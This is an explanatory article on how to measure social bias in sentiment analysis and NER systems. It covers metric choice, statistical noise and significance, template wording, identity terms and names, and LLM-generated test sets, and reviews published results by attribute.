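Keeping the sign is useful only if the tester reports each group separately. If the groups are equally large, the signed differences from the overall rate add up to zero. For example, FNRs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 give differences of −0.05, −0.05 and +0.10. The absolute values add up to 0.20, but half of that comes from the two groups with below-average error rates.

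An average over all groups can also hide a serious problem in one of them. In Czarnowska and colleagues' NER results, correctly averaged metrics were small even though the model did clearly worse on some groups of countries. They recommend reporting results for each group whenever possible.

### Three groups or thirteen

In the same study, age had 3 groups and disability had 13. Suppose that all groups are the same size and that, for each attribute, one group has an FNR of 0.20 and the others have 0.05. The gap between that group and the others is the same for both attributes, but most of the metrics give different values.

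| What the tester reports | 3 groups | 13 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Summed difference from the overall rate | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Average difference from the overall rate | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| Mean gap between pairs of groups | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| Sum of the gaps between pairs, divided by the number of groups | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Range | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The system looks more biased on disability if the differences are summed, but more than three times as biased on age if they are averaged. The overall FNR is 0.10 for age, which has 3 groups, and 0.062 for disability, which has 13, so the affected group is further from the overall rate for disability. Each of the other twelve disability groups also adds 0.012 to the sum.

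The fourth row follows the disparity score, a metric that sums the gaps between pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. With 3 groups there are also 3 pairs, so the mistake makes no difference. With 13 groups there are 78 pairs, so the result is six times too high.

Czarnowska and colleagues argue that a metric should not depend on the number of groups, and they criticise the false positive and false negative equality differences for not dividing by that number. Dividing works when the share of affected groups stays the same. If 1 group out of 3 has an FNR of 0.20, the sum of the differences is 0.20 and the average is 0.067. If 4 groups out of 12 have that FNR, the sum rises to 0.80 but the average is still 0.067. But if only one group is affected, dividing by a larger number of groups makes its problem look smaller, so the average can't replace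 the separate results for each group.

The range stays at 0.15 in the table, so it looks like the best choice for comparing attributes, but it has a different weakness when the error rates are noisy.

### How noise creates apparent bias

A measured error rate depends partly on which sentences happen to be in the test. Even if a system treats every group equally, the measured rates will differ slightly between groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest tends to grow with the number of groups.

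Quality-control engineers use a standard table to deal with the same problem when they measure variation in a factory's products. University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives the expected range as 1.693 standard errors for 3 measurements and 3.336 for 13. According to SAS's *D2 Function*, these constants are based on the assumption that the measurements are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and spread.

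Suppose the true FNR is 0.10 for every group and the tester has 100 independent positive sentences for each. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 0.03. The expected range is therefore about 0.05 for the three age groups and 0.10 for the thirteen disability groups, even though the system has no bias. To bring the disability figure down to 0.05, the tester would need almost four times as many sentences per group.

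Other metrics have the same problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the range, the ratio of highest to lowest, the average absolute difference and the variance. In simulations, all six overestimated the true differences. The overestimate grew when 5,000 people were split evenly into more groups, because each group had fewer people. Random errors raise some groups' results and lower others', and these errors don't cancel out because the metrics ignore the direction of each difference.

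For the variance, the size of the overestimate is known exactly if the groups' errors are independent:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction subtracts the last term. In the example with FNRs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, the measured variance is 0.0075. With 100 positive sentences per group, the average squared standard error is about 0.0009, so the corrected variance is 0.0066. With only 20 sentences per group, the correction is about 0.0043, which is more than half of the measured variance.

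The tester also needs an interval that shows how uncertain the result is. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test results with replacement and recalculates the metric. The original results already contain noise and resampling adds more, so Lum and colleagues subtract both in their "double-corrected" estimator. They tested it on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, with no true differences between groups. The double-corrected 95% intervals contained the true value in 99.7% of the simulations, while the uncorrected and single-corrected intervals never did.

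The correction can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. Some groups were tiny, and people over 85 made up just 0.1% of the test data.

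Merging small groups or leaving them out would reduce the noise but also remove the people the test is meant to protect. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead estimates all the groups' results together in one statistical model. It reports considerably more accurate estimates than analyzing each group separately, including for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), a study of toxicity classifiers, recommends bootstrap intervals and a cautious reading of results for small groups.

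### Shared templates

The calculations above assume that the groups' errors are independent. Template tests break this assumption in two ways, which have opposite effects.

All the groups share the same templates. If a template is hard to classify, the model may get it wrong for every group, which raises all the error rates without changing the differences between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about two models that answer the same questions. The more their scores rise and fall together, the less noisy the difference between them is. If the errors of every pair of groups have a correlation of ρ, the expected range is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the false range of 0.10 for disability to about 0.07. It would also halve how much noise adds to the variance, so the correction from Lum and colleagues would subtract too much and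 could hide a real difference.

Each group also has several identity terms, and the tester inserts all of them into the same templates. Twenty positive templates with five terms each produce 100 sentences, which provide less information than 100 unrelated sentences. If the model always gets a template right or wrong for all five terms, there are only 20 independent observations, and the standard error in the earlier example is 0.067 instead of 0.03. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a test that translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and 3 times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

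Some of this extra uncertainty cancels when the tester compares groups, because hard templates are often hard for every group. It doesn't cancel if a template is hard only for one group, for example because "blind" has a second meaning in that sentence. The overall effect could therefore be to raise or lower the uncertainty. A sensible solution is to resample whole templates, keeping all versions of each together, so that the bootstrap reproduces both kinds of dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

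### Significance and size

Some bias metrics estimate the size of a difference between groups. A significance test calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if the system treated all groups equally. Size alone doesn't determine whether a difference is significant.

Suppose a model scores old people 0.001 lower than young people in each of 60 templates. If the direction were random, the chance of the same group scoring lower every time would be about 2 in 10¹⁸. The difference is almost certainly real, but it would hardly ever change a label. Czarnowska and colleagues found a milder case with nationality, which had the least bias of the seven attributes but still gave statistically significant results. They used the Friedman test, which ranks the groups within each template and checks whether some rank consistently higher, ignoring how far apart their scores are. The average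 equality gaps also depend only on the order of the scores, so the researchers place them between bias metrics and significance tests.

In the opposite case, a system misses 1 of 20 positive sentences about young people and 4 of 20 about old people. The difference is 15 percentage points, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.34 if the sentences are independent. A gap this large could easily be due to chance, and 20 sentences per group are too few to tell whether the system treats the groups differently.

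Ivrissimtzis and colleagues connect the two ideas by using the sample size needed to detect a gap as a measure of bias. The fewer examples are needed, the greater the bias. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

where z_α and z_β depend on how often the tester accepts a false alarm or a missed difference. With their settings, detecting the gap between 0.05 and 0.20 takes about 76 examples per group. The gap between 0.001 and 0.004, which has the same ratio, takes about 4,300. The measure is less suitable as a guide to harm. Error rates of 0 and 0.10 count as much more biased than 0.20 and 0.30, because they need 42 examples instead of 319, although in both cases one group suffers ten extra errors per hundred.

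Testing every pair of groups also produces false alarms. Disability has 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% level a tester should expect about four false alarms even if the system is perfectly fair. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, studied the same problem with models in place of groups. In simulations with four equally good models, testing all six pairs produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test of all four models together. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a joint test, such as the Friedman test, and comparing pairs only if it finds a difference, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

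A tester can consider both size and significance by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) does this for software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment. It compares the confidence interval for each difference with a tolerance band, and requires at least an 80% chance of detecting a meaningful difference before concluding that there is none. With a tolerance of 5 points, a 2-point gap with an interval from 1 to 3 is statistically significant but acceptable. The 15-point gap in the test with 20 sentences per group has an interval from about −5 to 35, which is too wide to support a finding of either bias or fairness.

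### Choosing metrics in three steps

Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting every available metric. They suggest narrowing the list in three steps:

1. Decide what question the test should answer, and choose the pairwise, background or multi-group formula accordingly.
2. Choose a scoring function that captures the type of bias in question, considering the practical consequences of each kind of error.
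3. Make the remaining choices, such as the comparison function.

The tester then keeps the smallest set of metrics that can identify the bias, preferably including at least one based on labels and one based on probabilities. A significance test can supplement these metrics. The tester should report the results of all the chosen metrics, whether or not they show bias.

Suppose a hotel chain uses a sentiment filter to sort guest messages. Staff answer negative messages the same day, and all others get an automatic reply. To find out whether complaints that mention a disability are more likely than other complaints to get only the automatic reply, the chain needs a background comparison, with complaints that don't mention a disability as the background and a separate result for each disability group.

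The harmful error is a missed complaint, so the score should be the FNR for the "negative" class. Labelling praise as negative, the error that most worried the researchers, would matter more if the chain published the sentiment labels next to guests' reviews. A signed difference in FNR suits message sorting because the chain needs to know which groups are worse off. The probability the model assigns to "negative" on genuine complaints would show whether some groups' messages are close to being missed.

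A bias test for a tool that removes names from medical records should measure whether the tool exposes some groups of patients more than others. A background comparison also works here, for example between each group's names and all names. The main score should be the false negative rate (FNR), because the hospital can't take back a name it has released, whereas masking an ordinary word only makes the record harder to read.

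The usual way of counting NER errors needs some adjustment for testing redaction tools. Czarnowska and colleagues count a name as found only if the system marks exactly the right words. If a redaction tool masks "Dr Albanir" instead of "Albanir", this method records a miss although nothing has leaked. It also records a miss if the tool mistakes the name for a place but still masks it. The tester should count a name as missed only if some part of it remains readable.

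The hospital should report both error rates, not just their difference. If the tool misses 0.1% of one group's names and 0.4% of another's, patients in the second group face four times the risk, even though the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. As calculated above, detecting such a gap reliably would take about 4,300 names per group, and more if many of the names appear in the same records. The hospital may be unable to use a probability-based metric if the tool returns only the edited text.

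### How much is left to judgement

The three steps don't determine which error is worse, which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. Two careful testers could follow them and choose different metrics for the same hotel chain. A careless or dishonest tester could choose whichever metric makes the system look best and justify the choice afterwards. Czarnowska and colleagues concede that there is no easy answer and that they can't be too prescriptive.

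*Choose Your Lenses* reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that those with extrinsic metrics usually reported three or fewer, typically without explaining the choice. It also tested a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, first on the original test set and then on a smaller one with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. One metric, related to equalized odds, fell from 2.27 to 0.35. Another, which measures whether a predicted occupation is equally likely to be correct for men and women, rose from 1.94 to 9.15. A researcher who reported only one of these metrics could have presented the change as either an improvement or a deterioration, even though the model was the same.

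It advises either justifying the choice of metrics or measuring many. This partly conflicts with the recommendation to report only a small set, but the two suit different purposes. A hotel chain that knows which error harms its guests has little use for twenty other metrics, and each extra one increases the chance of a false alarm. A researcher who claims that a new method reduces bias in general has no single harm to focus on, so a broad set of metrics is more convincing.

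Testers can limit selective reporting by fixing the metrics, groups and tolerance before they see any results. Choosing the tolerance still requires judgement. Lum and colleagues offer corrections that remove much of the statistical error, but they say no measurement can show whether a disparity is acceptable, because that depends on how people will use the system.

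## How test sentences and identity terms shape the result

Ordinary datasets rarely record which groups a text mentions, so most testers write their own sentences. The wording of those sentences and the identity terms in them can change the measured bias as much as the choice of metric can.

### Building a test set from templates

A tester usually works in four steps:

1. Write templates, such as "I liked that ___ writer".
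2. List the identity terms for each protected group.
3. Fill each slot with every term that fits.
4. Give each sentence its correct label. The label belongs to the template, so every version of a sentence has the same one.

Czarnowska and colleagues wrote 60 sentiment templates for each attribute. Thirty were generic, with slots for an adjective or noun phrase that names a group, and the other 30 were specific to the attribute.

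| Label | Generic template | Nationality template |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | I liked that ___ writer. | The next ACL will be in the beautiful ___! |
| Neutral | The main character was ___. | ___ is UK's most important trading partner. |
| Negative | Being ___ makes life really hard. | ___ is the worst holiday destination. |

The test sentences for named entity recognition come from 22 templates, each with a slot for a country, in which every word was tagged by hand.

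The identity terms came from Wikipedia, Wiktionary and two earlier studies. The list for people with several genders includes "hermaphrodite", which many people find insulting. If a system gives that word a low sentiment score, it may have learned that the word is an insult, which is different from being biased against the group.

Some counterfactual metrics need exactly one sentence per group. For these, the researchers formed every combination of one term from each group and sampled 100 when there were too many. For example, three groups of ten terms each produce 1,000 combinations per template.

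Templates are easy to produce, and the tester knows both the group and the correct label for each sentence. But the sentences are short and simple. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that even small differences between groups are worrying when the sentiment is this obvious. A system that passes this easy test could still treat groups differently in longer or less direct text.

### Rewording the templates

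If a template test measures a stable property of a system, rewording the templates without changing their meaning should make little difference to the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, checked this on four tasks. They reworded templates from published bias tests by hand, changing the tense or punctuation, switching between active and passive, using synonyms or adding a few harmless words. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". A small group of NLP experts reviewed the new versions and kept those that a majority approved. All the models they tested were versions of RoBERTa.

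For sentiment, they reworded seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a widely used test of gender and race bias, in 40 ways. For each template, a significance test compared the probability of "positive" for sentences about men and about women. Six of the seven originals favoured men, and one showed no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 gave a different result from their original:

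- Nine went from favouring men to no significant difference.
- Three went from no significant difference to favouring men.
- One went from favouring men to favouring women.

These figures make the sentiment results look less stable than they are. Twelve of the 13 changes were only between significant and not significant, which can happen when the bias has hardly changed. Of the 40 rewordings, 28 still favoured men. Some rewordings also changed the meaning slightly, such as one that replaced a statement about a person's feelings with one about their situation. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on a single template, but weaker evidence against averaging over many.

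The other three tasks were toxicity detection, inference and word prediction. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A woman bought a car" follows from "An accountant bought a car". The correct answer is always "neutral", because the accountant could be a man or a woman. In the word prediction task, the measure is the share of character traits that the model associates more with men than with women.

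| Task | Original templates | Rewordings | Measure | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 5 | 43 | False positive equality difference | 7.69 | 5.78 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 43 | False negative equality difference | 1.22 | 2.77 |
| Inference | 1 | 3 | Gender gap in "neutral" answers | −0.114 | 0.028 |
| Word prediction | 1 | 4 | Positive traits associated with men | 21.7% | 52.5% |

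Results for the two tasks with only one original template were especially sensitive to wording. In the word prediction template, changing "is" to "was" raised the share of positive traits associated with men to 66.5%, while changing "is" to "can be described as" lowered that share to 6.1%. The toxicity test had five templates, but one supplied about 95% of the sentences, so the overall result mostly reflected that template.

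Recent language models are also sensitive to wording. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models five equivalent versions of a question, and the model's choice changed at least once in 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of these changes are random. On a smaller matched set, three different wordings changed 10.5% of the choices on average, while asking the identical question three times changed 6.3%. The models ranked in nearly the same order under four of the five wordings, but the order differed more under the fifth.

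*BanglaBBQ* (2026), a question-answering test in English and Bangla, found that the wording of the prompt changed the size of the bias but not its direction. The English bias score of GPT-4.1-mini ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings. A tester could use any of the three to check whether a model favours a stereotype, but has to use the same one for both models when comparing two.

Rewording can also change which questions a model answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places and the people who live there. Reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate residents' intelligence from 10% to 61% in one version of the test. A bias score based only on answered questions would then cover far fewer places.

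Templates may also exaggerate the size of a difference. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart two groups are in a model's internal representations, using both templates and more natural paraphrases. The separation was roughly half as large with the paraphrases, although the groups were still easy to tell apart. This is an intrinsic measure, so the effect on a sentiment system's output could differ.

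### Separating the data from the metric

Researchers usually publish a test set together with a metric, and later users adopt both. *Choose Your Lenses* argues that the two are separate choices. Its main example is WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. The correct answer fits a gender stereotype in one sentence of each pair and contradicts it in the other. The original metric is the difference in performance between the two kinds of sentence. A tester could also use the same sentences to count how often a system picks the stereotypical answer, or to compare the probabilities that a language model gives to each sentence. These metrics measure different things, although they are all called "gender bias".

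Changing the test data can reverse a conclusion even when the metric stays the same. The study calculated the gap in precision between women and men in each occupation for its model that predicts occupations from biographies. On the original test set, the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in that occupation in the training data. On the smaller test set, balanced between men and women, the correlation was −0.89. When the study used the gap in true positive rate instead, the correlation barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75.

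The likely reason is that precision, like the false discovery rate, depends on how common the true cases are. Over 90% of the nurses in the data are women, so the model is more likely to be right when it labels a woman as a nurse than when it labels a man as one. Balancing the test set removes this advantage and reveals that the model labels too many women as nurses.

The study also examined an intrinsic metric, which measures how easily gender can be recovered from a model's internal representations. This metric explained 57% of the variation in one extrinsic metric across models when the researchers calculated it on the biographies, but only 2.5% when they calculated it on WinoBias.

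*Choose Your Lenses* recommends keeping either the metric or the data fixed, for example by applying one metric to several datasets. It also recommends balanced test sets. They make it easier to see what the model has learned, but a company that wants to know how many of its users are affected also needs data with the proportions that occur in practice.

### When a swap is a fair test

A counterfactual test assumes that changing the identity term leaves the correct answer the same. This is reasonable for "I liked that ___ writer", because "liked" settles the sentiment whoever the writer is. It is less certain when the identity term adds meaning of its own:

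- "My old boss" can mean an elderly boss or a former one, while "my young boss" has only the first kind of meaning.
- "Being deaf makes life really hard" is a familiar complaint, but "Being heterosexual makes life really hard" sounds like a joke.
- "The next speaker travelled all the way from Norway" suggests a long journey if the conference is in Australia, but not if it is in Sweden.
- Praise for a country's fight against inequality may sound sincere for Norway and sarcastic for a very unequal country.

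Bias is hardest to judge in neutral templates. One generic template reads "I recently found out that Alex is ___", and the disability groups include chronic illness. Most readers would take a friend's chronic illness as bad news, although the writer expresses no attitude. A negative score is an error if sentiment means the writer's attitude, but it may be right if sentiment means the emotional tone of the text. Under the second definition, the system shouldn't give the same score to "I recently found out that Alex is an adult".

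The tester could ask people to label the completed sentences instead of using the template's label. That would catch jokes, sarcasm and double meanings, but some annotators would mark "I recently found out that Alex is deaf" as negative, and many deaf people would say that this is the prejudice the test should detect. The tester has to decide which label is correct and report that decision.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by using questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. For example, its salary questions gave the job, the company, the city and the applicant's education and experience, so any difference between groups was hard to justify. A sentiment tester can similarly rely mainly on sentences that express a clear opinion about something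 other than the group, such as a hotel room.

Swaps are easier to justify in NER because the system should recognise every country as a place. The main exceptions are names that could also refer to a person or an ordinary object.

### Names or explicit terms

Explicit terms ("a Black man") and names ("Tyrone") often give different results.

Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, used BBQ, a set of questions about short stories involving two people from different groups. In the ambiguous stories, the correct answer is "unknown", and a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. The researchers replaced nationalities with typical first names, so "the Indian family" became "Santhosh's family". The bias score fell by 53% to 86% for all six models. For GPT-4o it fell from 0.035 to 0.006, and for Claude Haiku from 0.290 to 0.091.

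This could mean that the models are fairer to people whose nationality they have to infer, or that they often fail to infer it. Claude Haiku's results support the second explanation. It guessed almost as often with names as with nationalities, giving wrong answers to 59% and 62% of the ambiguous questions respectively. But the share of its guesses that matched the stereotype fell from about 73% with nationalities to 58% with names, close to the 50% expected if it could infer nothing from the names. Names are also an imprecise guide to nationality. Pelosio and colleagues point out that "Mohammed" is now among the most registered names in the UK.

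Tonneau and colleagues tested whether models recognise signals of a user's race or gender. They asked three models for advice on health, salaries and legal problems, using 14.8 million prompts that conveyed these attributes through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or, for race only, dialect. They then asked the models to infer the user's race. With an explicit label, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time. With names, it did so only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. The models could answer "unknown", so the low figures may partly reflect "unknown" answers rather than wrong ones. A name could also still affect the advice when the model did not identify the user's race.

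The type of signal affected the models' answers more than the group did. The changes a signal caused correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of signal, but at only about 0.66 between different signals for the same group. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. A tester who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority about the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time. The models were answering requests for advice, so the exact figures may not apply to sentiment analysis.

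*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly models associate Straattaal, an urban youth language, with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. Explicitly stating the ethnic background and the language variety increased the bias score by 0.36, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This effect is in the same direction as the BBQ results.

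Names also carry several signals. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small models to choose which of two first names best fitted a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. The order of the names had the largest effect, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. If a tester's "Black" names are also rarer or more typical of a younger generation than the "White" names, race may explain little of a difference in scores. Matching the lists on age and popularity can reduce the problem, but names also suggest social class, which is harder to match.

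Explicit terms make it clear which group the test concerns, but people seldom write "I am a White woman" in a hotel review. Names are more realistic, but a small difference may only show that the system didn't recognise the group from the name. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each separately. The sentences should also stay the same across signals. Czarnowska and colleagues had to write 30 extra templates for male and female names because their generic slots only fit explicit terms, so their results for "woman" and "Anna" are partly based on different sentences.

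### A country or its people

The nationality templates of Czarnowska and colleagues mostly describe a country or its companies, for example as a holiday destination or a trading partner. A system that scores "Chad is the worst holiday destination" lower than the same sentence about Norway treats the two countries differently, but it may not treat reviews by Chadian and Norwegian guests differently.

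Other researchers define "nationality" differently. *BiasFinder* (2021), a tool for testing sentiment systems, defines country-of-origin bias by the person a text refers to. It replaces a person's name in a real text with names from other countries. *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (2023) uses demonyms, the words for a country's people, to prompt GPT-2 for stories. Testers working in English have to choose between a country's name and its demonym, such as "Norway" and "Norwegian", but the two are almost the same in Chinese because, as *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024) explains, adding the character for "person" to a country's name turns it into the word for its people.

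Demonyms refer to people more directly than country names do, but they still carry associations with the country. In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023), "Syrian", "Israeli" and "Afghan" consistently received negative sentiment scores. The study attributes this partly to political conflict, since texts containing these words are often about war. The scores can still harm people from those countries, but the cause matters for fixing the system.

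Replacing names in real text is probably the best test of how a system treats people from different countries. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, did this with tweets and several widely used classifiers. Changing the country associated with a name altered hate speech predictions by up to 23% and predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%. The method avoids the artificial wording of templates, but it depends on how well a name signals a country.

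### Test sentences written by language models

A language model can write far more varied sentences than a tester with a list of templates. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, built a system that does this for sentiment analysis. The tester enters only an attribute and its groups, such as "gender: he, she", and the language model does the rest:

1. It lists ideas that stereotypes connect with each group, such as "engineer" or "nurturer".
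2. It writes sentences that combine a group with one of these ideas.
3. It rewrites each sentence for the other groups. If nothing changes, the sentence didn't mention the group, and the system discards it.
4. It produces further versions with different words, different grammar or new topics, and rewrites these for the other groups too.

The fourth step includes an instruction to reverse the sentiment of some sentences, because between 78% and 93% of the first versions were positive.

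The researchers tested 14 sentiment models on sentences generated with ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The ChatGPT set contains 5,898 test cases, each made up of versions of one sentence for different groups. Its sentences averaged 22 words and used 5,693 different words in total, compared with 7 and 135 in the template-based Equity Evaluation Corpus.

A model failed a test case if its label changed between groups or its score changed by more than 0.2. The average failure rate for gender was 5.8% on the new test and 4.7% on the templates. For race, the rates were 11.2% and 7.2%, but this comparison is less fair because the new test had five racial groups while the templates came in pairs. A model fails if any two versions differ, so having more groups gave each model more chances to fail.

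Varying the test sentences revealed failures that the original test sentences missed. On average, the original sentences exposed about 118 failures per model, changes in wording exposed another 51, and changes in grammar another 8. One model treated "he" and "she" alike when the sentence began with the pronoun, but differently when it began with "Immersed in coding". This supports Seshadri and colleagues' finding that a single wording can hide bias as well as exaggerate it.

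The main limitation is that many swaps were invalid. The system automatically rejected 17.6% of the test cases, and two of the researchers checked the rest by hand and removed another 635. The language model sometimes took "straight" to mean strict, and it turned a Christian Sunday school into a Muslim "Friday school", which as far as the researchers know doesn't exist. It also added stereotypes, such as treating "White" as another word for "American".

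Some doubtful cases passed the checks. More than one sentiment model failed an example about a woman who communicates easily with a sign language interpreter. One version calls her autistic and the other calls her a wheelchair user, and neither term explains why she needs an interpreter. In another example, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones, so a difference in score could come from the adjective. Kardkovács and colleagues treat a higher failure rate as a sign of a better test set, but faulty swaps also raise the failure rate. They advise people to inspect the generated sentences and not to use the system as the only test of bias.

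## Sentiment analysis: results for each attribute

Czarnowska and colleagues trained their two sentiment classifiers on tweets from SemEval-2018, a public competition in language analysis. The two-class model labeled 90% of the competition's development tweets correctly, and the three-class model, which adds a "neutral" label, labeled 73% correctly. Of the seven attributes, disability was the most affected and nationality the least, according to their bias metrics for the positive class.

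They also ran a significance test for each attribute. For every template, they averaged the probability of "positive" over each group's identity terms, then checked whether some groups consistently scored higher than others.

| Attribute | Number of groups | p-value, two classes | p-value, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 13 | 9.67 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Religion | 10 | 1.14 × 10⁻²³ | 8.24 × 10⁻³⁶ |
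| Sexual orientation | 5 | 2.76 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.49 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Gender (explicit terms) | 8 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.80 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Race | 6 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.44 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Nationality | 6 | 1.61 × 10⁻² | 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Age | 3 | 4.86 × 10⁻² | 4.81 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gender (names) | 2 | 0.872 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁶ |

### Why the p-values don't rank the attributes

The p-values follow the number of groups in each attribute more closely than they follow the metrics, so they don't reliably rank the attributes by size of bias. Disability has both the smallest p-values and the worst results on the metrics. But nationality, the least affected attribute on the metrics, has a smaller p-value than age for both models, and a smaller one than race for the three-class model.

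For every row except the last, the researchers used the Friedman test, whose statistic is

Q = n(k − 1)W

where n is the number of templates and k is the number of groups. W, known as Kendall's W, measures how far the templates agree on the order of the groups, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time).

The three-class p-values, with 60 templates, imply that W, which measures how much the templates agree, is about 0.48 for sexual orientation, 0.33 for disability, 0.28 for age and 0.25 for nationality. The templates agreed almost as well about age as about disability, yet the p-value for disability is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁶, mostly because disability has thirteen groups and age has three. With thirteen groups and the same W, age would have a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. Like the p-value, W doesn't measure the size of the bias, because it ignores how far apart the scores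 are.

The two-class results for nationality and age are also weaker than they look, because neither would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The researchers ran eight tests on each model, so the correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006.

The last row compares sentences with typical female and male names. The two-class model gave no significant difference (p = 0.87), but the three-class model gave a clear, though small, one. Both models started from RoBERTa and used data from the same competition, but the two-class model was trained without neutral tweets. A name can move probability from "positive" to "neutral" only in the three-class model. The set of labels can therefore affect whether a test finds a difference between female and male names.

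### A bias test for two hundred systems

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, asked fifty teams in the same competition to run their systems on a second set of sentences, and told them only afterwards that it was a test for bias. The set, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus, contains 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "My daughter feels devastated", and four are neutral, as in "I saw my daughter in the market".

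Each of the teams' 219 submissions predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, either the intensity of one emotion (anger, fear, joy or sadness) or valence, which is how positive the writer's state of mind is. For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the scores for ten pairs of phrases, such as "my son" and "my daughter", and the average scores for 20 male and 20 female names. For race, they compared the average scores for 20 names common among African Americans and 20 common among European Americans. Because they ran two tests on each submission, they counted a difference as significant only if the p-value was below 0.05/438.

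These are the results for the 36 valence submissions, which are the closest to ordinary sentiment analysis:

| Comparison | Higher for the first group | Higher for the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| African American and European American names | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems rated sentences about women as slightly more positive and sentences with African American names as slightly less positive. Most systems also gave these latter sentences higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, which fits a common stereotype.

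The score differences were mostly small. They averaged 0.03 or less in the submissions with significant bias, but changing the gender in a single sentence could move the score by as much as 0.34. Bias was more widespread for race than for gender, but the differences were smaller, perhaps partly because averaging over 20 names hides large differences between individual names.

A system with no significant difference was not necessarily fair. On anger, 12 submissions showed no significant gender bias, but changing the gender in a sentence still moved their scores by about 0.04 on average, about twice as much as in the biased submissions. The bias wasn't significant because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. These systems would score as the most sensitive to gender on a metric that uses absolute differences. Most submissions without significant bias also did badly on real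 tweets.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not determine where the bias came from because they didn't know which resources each team had used. Their own baseline learned only from the individual words in the competition's training tweets and also showed a small bias, so some of the bias comes from the training data. Many teams also used word lists and language models trained on other text, which could add to the bias or mask it.

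### Age

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested 15 popular sentiment tools on sentences from a community of older bloggers, many of whom wrote about age discrimination. They selected 121 sentences that used "old" to describe people or ageing, and made a second version of each by replacing "old" with "young". Each tool labelled every sentence negative, neutral or positive.

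In their best-known result, a regression found that changing "old" to "young" multiplied the odds of a positive label, as opposed to a neutral one, by 1.66 (95% interval 1.30 to 2.11). This is the source of the claim that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to get a positive label, but the share of positive labels rises by less than the odds do. For example, if a tool labels the "old" sentences 30% positive, 40% neutral and 30% negative, and the balance between neutral and negative stays the same, the share of positive labels rises from 30% to about 42%, a relative increase of less than 40%. The odds of a negative label did not change significantly.

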